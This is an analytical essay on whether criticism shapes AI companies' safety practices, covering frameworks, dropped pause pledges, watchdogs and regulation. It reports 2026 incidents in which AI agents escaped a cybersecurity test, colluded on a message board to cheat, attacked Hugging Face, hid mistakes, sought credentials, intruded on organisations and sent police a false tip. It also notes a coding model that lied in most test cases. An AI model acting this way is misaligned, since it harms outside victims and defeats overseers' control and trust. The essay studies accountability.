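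A short card appeared about three weeks after the release. Criticism probably hurried Google, because the card came out before the model became generally available in June. But the card said so little about dangerous abilities that experts complained again, and in August 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its international commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them. In November it released Gemini 3 Pro with a card and a separate report on severe risks. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August, so the law may explain that improvement at least as well as the criticism does.

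A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that it scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later said that Google had also done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean the public had used it for seven days without a published evaluation.

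xAI was much slower. In February 2025, the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit, it published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders. It promised a revised version within three months and missed that date too. The fuller version came in August, six months after the original deadline.

Under the new framework's unusually clear limit, xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49 per cent of the time, just within the limit. That score may be a coincidence, or the limit may have influenced how xAI trained the model, although it gave the company no reason to reduce the rate far below 50 per cent.

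### A watchdog and the answers it gets

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a small American non-profit that Tyler Johnston founded in 2024. The group works mainly by reading company documents closely. Its Watchtower website tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies, and its staff compare the commitments in each policy with the documents the company publishes when it releases a model. If the two don't match, they ask the company why and publish the reply with their own analysis. Anyone can check this evidence, but it is limited to what companies make public, so the group cannot tell whether a company that reported no test ran one privately.

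The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex brought no visible change to the release. OpenAI launched this coding model in February 2026 and classified it as the company's first with "High" ability in cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

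OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure this ability. According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both found the wording clear. OpenAI kept to its reading and left the model on sale.

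Five months later, other OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test. The complaint had been about this kind of danger, though nobody has shown that the disputed safeguards would have prevented the breakout.

Google, xAI and OpenAI all defended themselves by interpreting rules they had written. Outsiders could disagree, but had no independent party to appeal to. Under California's SB 53, a company can be punished for breaking its own framework, so these interpretations matter more, but companies still write the frameworks. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as one does for company accounts in the United States.

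OpenAI has also answered critics through the courts. In 2025, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, it sent legal demands for documents to the Midas Project and several other non-profits, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Johnston, of the Midas Project, denied that Musk funded his group and said the demand covered its funding and its communications about OpenAI's restructuring. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. A large company can absorb legal bills that would close a small watchdog, so a demand like this could discourage criticism even if it had a legitimate purpose.

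### Did safety frameworks start a race to the top?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies to get the same credit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top".

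| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes its policy, including the promise to pause |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | 16 companies | Promise at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks by February 2025 |
| February 2025 | Meta and xAI | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft |
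| April 2025 | OpenAI | Says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause |

The documents did spread. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report, which counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It is harder to say how much of this was imitation. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and companies also made the Seoul promises to governments. Z.ai made the same promise as its Western rivals but never published a framework. The later companies needed a summit and a deadline, so the wish to match Anthropic's reputation was not enough by itself. But Anthropic's policy gave those governments a working example to ask others to copy, which may have been its largest contribution.

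The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", in Axios' wording.

At least three of the four have justified the change by pointing to competitors. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would relax its requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would publicly acknowledge doing so. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that some precautions do society little good unless every relevant developer takes them, and that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on what others did. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its pledge.

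Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A test that found such capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise that binds one company can make its safety tests less trustworthy, because the people who interpret the tests know that an alarming result could badly harm the company.

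In July 2024 two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not accept the cost. The outcome fits their argument, but it also fits Karnofsky's more sympathetic account, because both predict that a company will drop an expensive promise that its rivals don't share.

Gallagher describes a further weakening in how Anthropic complied with SB 53, which it had supported. Just before the act took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its more detailed scaling policy. Gallagher considers the compliance document much thinner, because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's most demanding promises therefore remained voluntary. Companies have an obvious motive to do this, since fines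 for breaking a published framework make it financially risky to publish an ambitious one.

Companies could still slow down after the pledge ended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after the incidents of that summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Neither company was following a pause rule, and outsiders had no agreed way to judge whether they had slowed down enough.

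### The agent incidents of 2026

The most serious test of how companies respond to exposure began on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after breaking out of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI deserves some credit for identifying itself, but the attack was already public and investigators might have traced it to the company.

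Anthropic's first disclosure was more clearly voluntary. The company responded to OpenAI's announcement by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the review found three intrusions, the earliest from April. Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Two of the organisations said they had not noticed the intrusions.

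| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | By mid-July 2026 | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models hide mistakes, seek credentials and upload files | From October 2025 | OpenAI | 16 September |
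| Claude sends police a false homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, in late September | 9 October |
| Claude files 20 visa applications on a live government site | May and August 2026 | Anthropic, in late September | 9 October |

Booth reports that many people called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs (2026) recorded early calls for more transparency. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations, investigate, and they published their findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had used a message board to cooperate on cheating in the test, and about 700 took part in the attack.

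The investigation also made OpenAI look worse. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that an OpenAI team had noticed activity on the message board in late May. Jackson and Ford found the details alarming, and the limits of the investigation even more alarming.

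In September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and set itself deadlines for disclosing future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases involving other organisations will take longer. Staff who want to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. OpenAI's Kai Chen said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common standard.

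Other responses are harder to attribute to the scandal. On 9 September OpenAI appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano to the board of the non-profit foundation that controls it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year after restructuring, describes the timing as more like a public relations move. It also notes that an agreement with California required OpenAI to add a director of this kind by late October. The agreement explains why OpenAI made an appointment, but the scandal may have contributed to its choice of a safety researcher.

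Anthropic's next disclosures annoyed the authorities more. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages, and the model sent Philadelphia police a message saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the message, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says that police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour, and said it was changing Claude's training.

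Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access is one of the clearest changes of conduct in these cases, since it makes some tests impossible or less realistic. But the company made the change when it published its report, before most of the criticism. Fear of the reaction may have contributed, and so may alarm at what the company had found.

### Governments step in

The White House responded to Anthropic's report the same day. Its new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Until then the administration had described its approach as voluntary.

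Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that within days the task force put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that defined a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that break through its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The guidance also covers near misses. This official definition should make it harder for companies to dispute whether rogue behaviour inside a laboratory counts as an incident.

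According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general was already investigating the Hugging Face attack when the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. News of the European Commission's requests for information broke the same day. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

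The Commission may now open formal investigations. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the AI Act's research exemption. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

### Was candour punished?

By early December, no regulator had fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents, and the main penalties had been investigations and bad publicity. Uncomfortably, the company that searched 141,000 test runs for intrusions received the same kind of European request as the company whose victim went public first. Developers that reported no comparable incidents avoided these inquiries. They may have had none, or they may not have done a similar search.

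Officials mostly objected to lateness and missing detail. The White House warned against "delayed notification", and the Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip. Penalties for delay should encourage prompt disclosure once a company knows about an incident, but most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic had noticed anything. A company that fears blame for slow detection could monitor its models better, or it could avoid looking through old records.

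A simple calculation shows when silence is tempting. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company $20 million in legal fees and lost business, and that it would cost $100 million if somebody else revealed the incident later. Admitting it is cheaper only when

chance of discovery > cost of admitting ÷ cost of exposure

which here means more than 20 per cent. OpenAI could expect discovery, because Hugging Face had called the police. Anthropic's chance was probably lower, since two of its three victims had noticed nothing. If it was 5 per cent, silence would have cost $5 million on average, a quarter of the cost of confessing.

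Anthropic admitted the breaches anyway. It may have cared about the victims or wanted to warn the industry, but it was also preparing to sell shares, and hiding the breaches from investors could have been very expensive. SB 53's reporting rules and the chance that an employee will talk to a journalist also make silence riskier.

Curi and colleagues observe that disclosures became more frequent over the autumn. The early inquiries therefore did not deter both companies from disclosing. But those inquiries are still open, and if they lead to large fines based mainly on what the companies volunteered, the next developer may decide not to disclose. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, like an honest warning about a model, can become evidence against the company that wrote it. A move towards strict liability would remove only part of this problem.

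American aviation offers a partial solution. If a pilot breaks a safety rule by accident and reports it to a NASA-run system within ten days, the regulator will generally waive the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, have recommended that AI reporting rules include near misses and encourage companies to be candid early. This protection suits near misses best. A company that has damaged someone else's systems should still pay for the damage, but a regulator could reduce its fine if it reports the incident quickly and make the fine much larger if it conceals it.

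### Should critics praise the leading company?

People who want safer AI disagree about whether to praise the company that does best. Supporters of praise argue that it rewards openness and encourages rivals to catch up, and that if the most open company is only criticised for what it reveals, the others will reveal less. Max Tegmark, whose institute ranks the companies, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He took the growing number of replies as a sign that companies care.

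Opponents answer that the best company in a careless industry may still be careless. Praise helps it recruit, win customers and influence laws, and it can use that goodwill to continue the race. They think critics should save their approval for acts that require a company to give something up, such as control over what outside evaluators publish, and not for essays about responsibility, which require almost no sacrifice.

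The first half of the frameworks' history favours the supporters, because rivals adopted policies like Anthropic's. So does the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records and both companies then published more. But that exchange began with a victim's announcement rather than praise, and White House criticism of the companies throughout the autumn didn't stop it.

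The retreat from pause pledges supports the opponents' case. Anthropic remained first in the AI Safety Index after dropping its pledge, because the ranking compares it with companies that had also retreated or never promised much. Suppose three companies' precautions deserve scores of 6, 4 and 3 out of 10, and adequate practice would score 8. If critics praise whichever company is ahead, the first can slip to 5 and still be praised. If they praise only companies that reach 8, none will be praised, and the company with 3 may see no point in trying.

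The opponents also point to lobbying. In October 2026 a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked to the press. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the bill much too weak. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put proposals the company had already published into legal language and left out some measures it would eventually like to see. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Legislators may give such a draft extra weight because of Anthropic's reputation, and may treat its limits as the most that a responsible company could accept. Public suspicion has also grown. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain from warning that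 their own systems could endanger humanity.

On balance, the cases support praising particular acts more than praising companies. Critics could commend Anthropic for reporting intrusions that the victims had missed and, in the same week, condemn it for weakening its framework. They can also withdraw praise for an act if the company reverses it. This gives the top-ranked company a reason to keep its promises and means a low-ranked one could earn praise too. The Future of Life Institute already does some of this by listing each company's progress next to its recommendations, though news reports tend to lead with the ranking.

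Even this approach is biased, because critics can judge only what they can see. Axios quotes Mistral's complaint that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers add their own safety controls. But developers that publish little have an advantage with critics like the Midas Project, because they have made fewer public promises that they could break.

### Why these cases are a poor sample

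Journalists and campaigners choose which cases to pursue, and the successes are easier to remember. Suppose critics make 100 complaints and companies act on ten of them. If reporters write about eight of those ten and only four of the other 90, two-thirds of the cases in the press will be successes, although criticism worked only a tenth of the time. Press coverage can also understate the effect of criticism, because there is no story when a company fixes a problem after a private warning or keeps a precaution because it fears a scandal.

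The cases are not independent either. Most involve OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, often with the same critics and while legislators were already considering new rules. None has a comparison as good as Johnson's, in which luck decided which employers OSHA would publicise. The Vox articles very likely caused OpenAI to change its exit agreements, because the remedy came soon afterwards and was specific to what they reported. For changes that took months, such as the arrival of embedded evaluators or Google's better documentation, the effect of criticism can't be separated from that of new laws.

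The Midas Project, which wrote the account of its own disputes, also has an obvious interest in showing that companies break their promises. Researchers could build a better record by listing every complaint on the day critics made it, stating what would count as a remedy, and checking the result after six months and again after two years. Watchtower already collects much of the material. Researchers could then work out how often companies change course, and compare the rate for complaints about paperwork with the rate for complaints whose remedy would delay a release.
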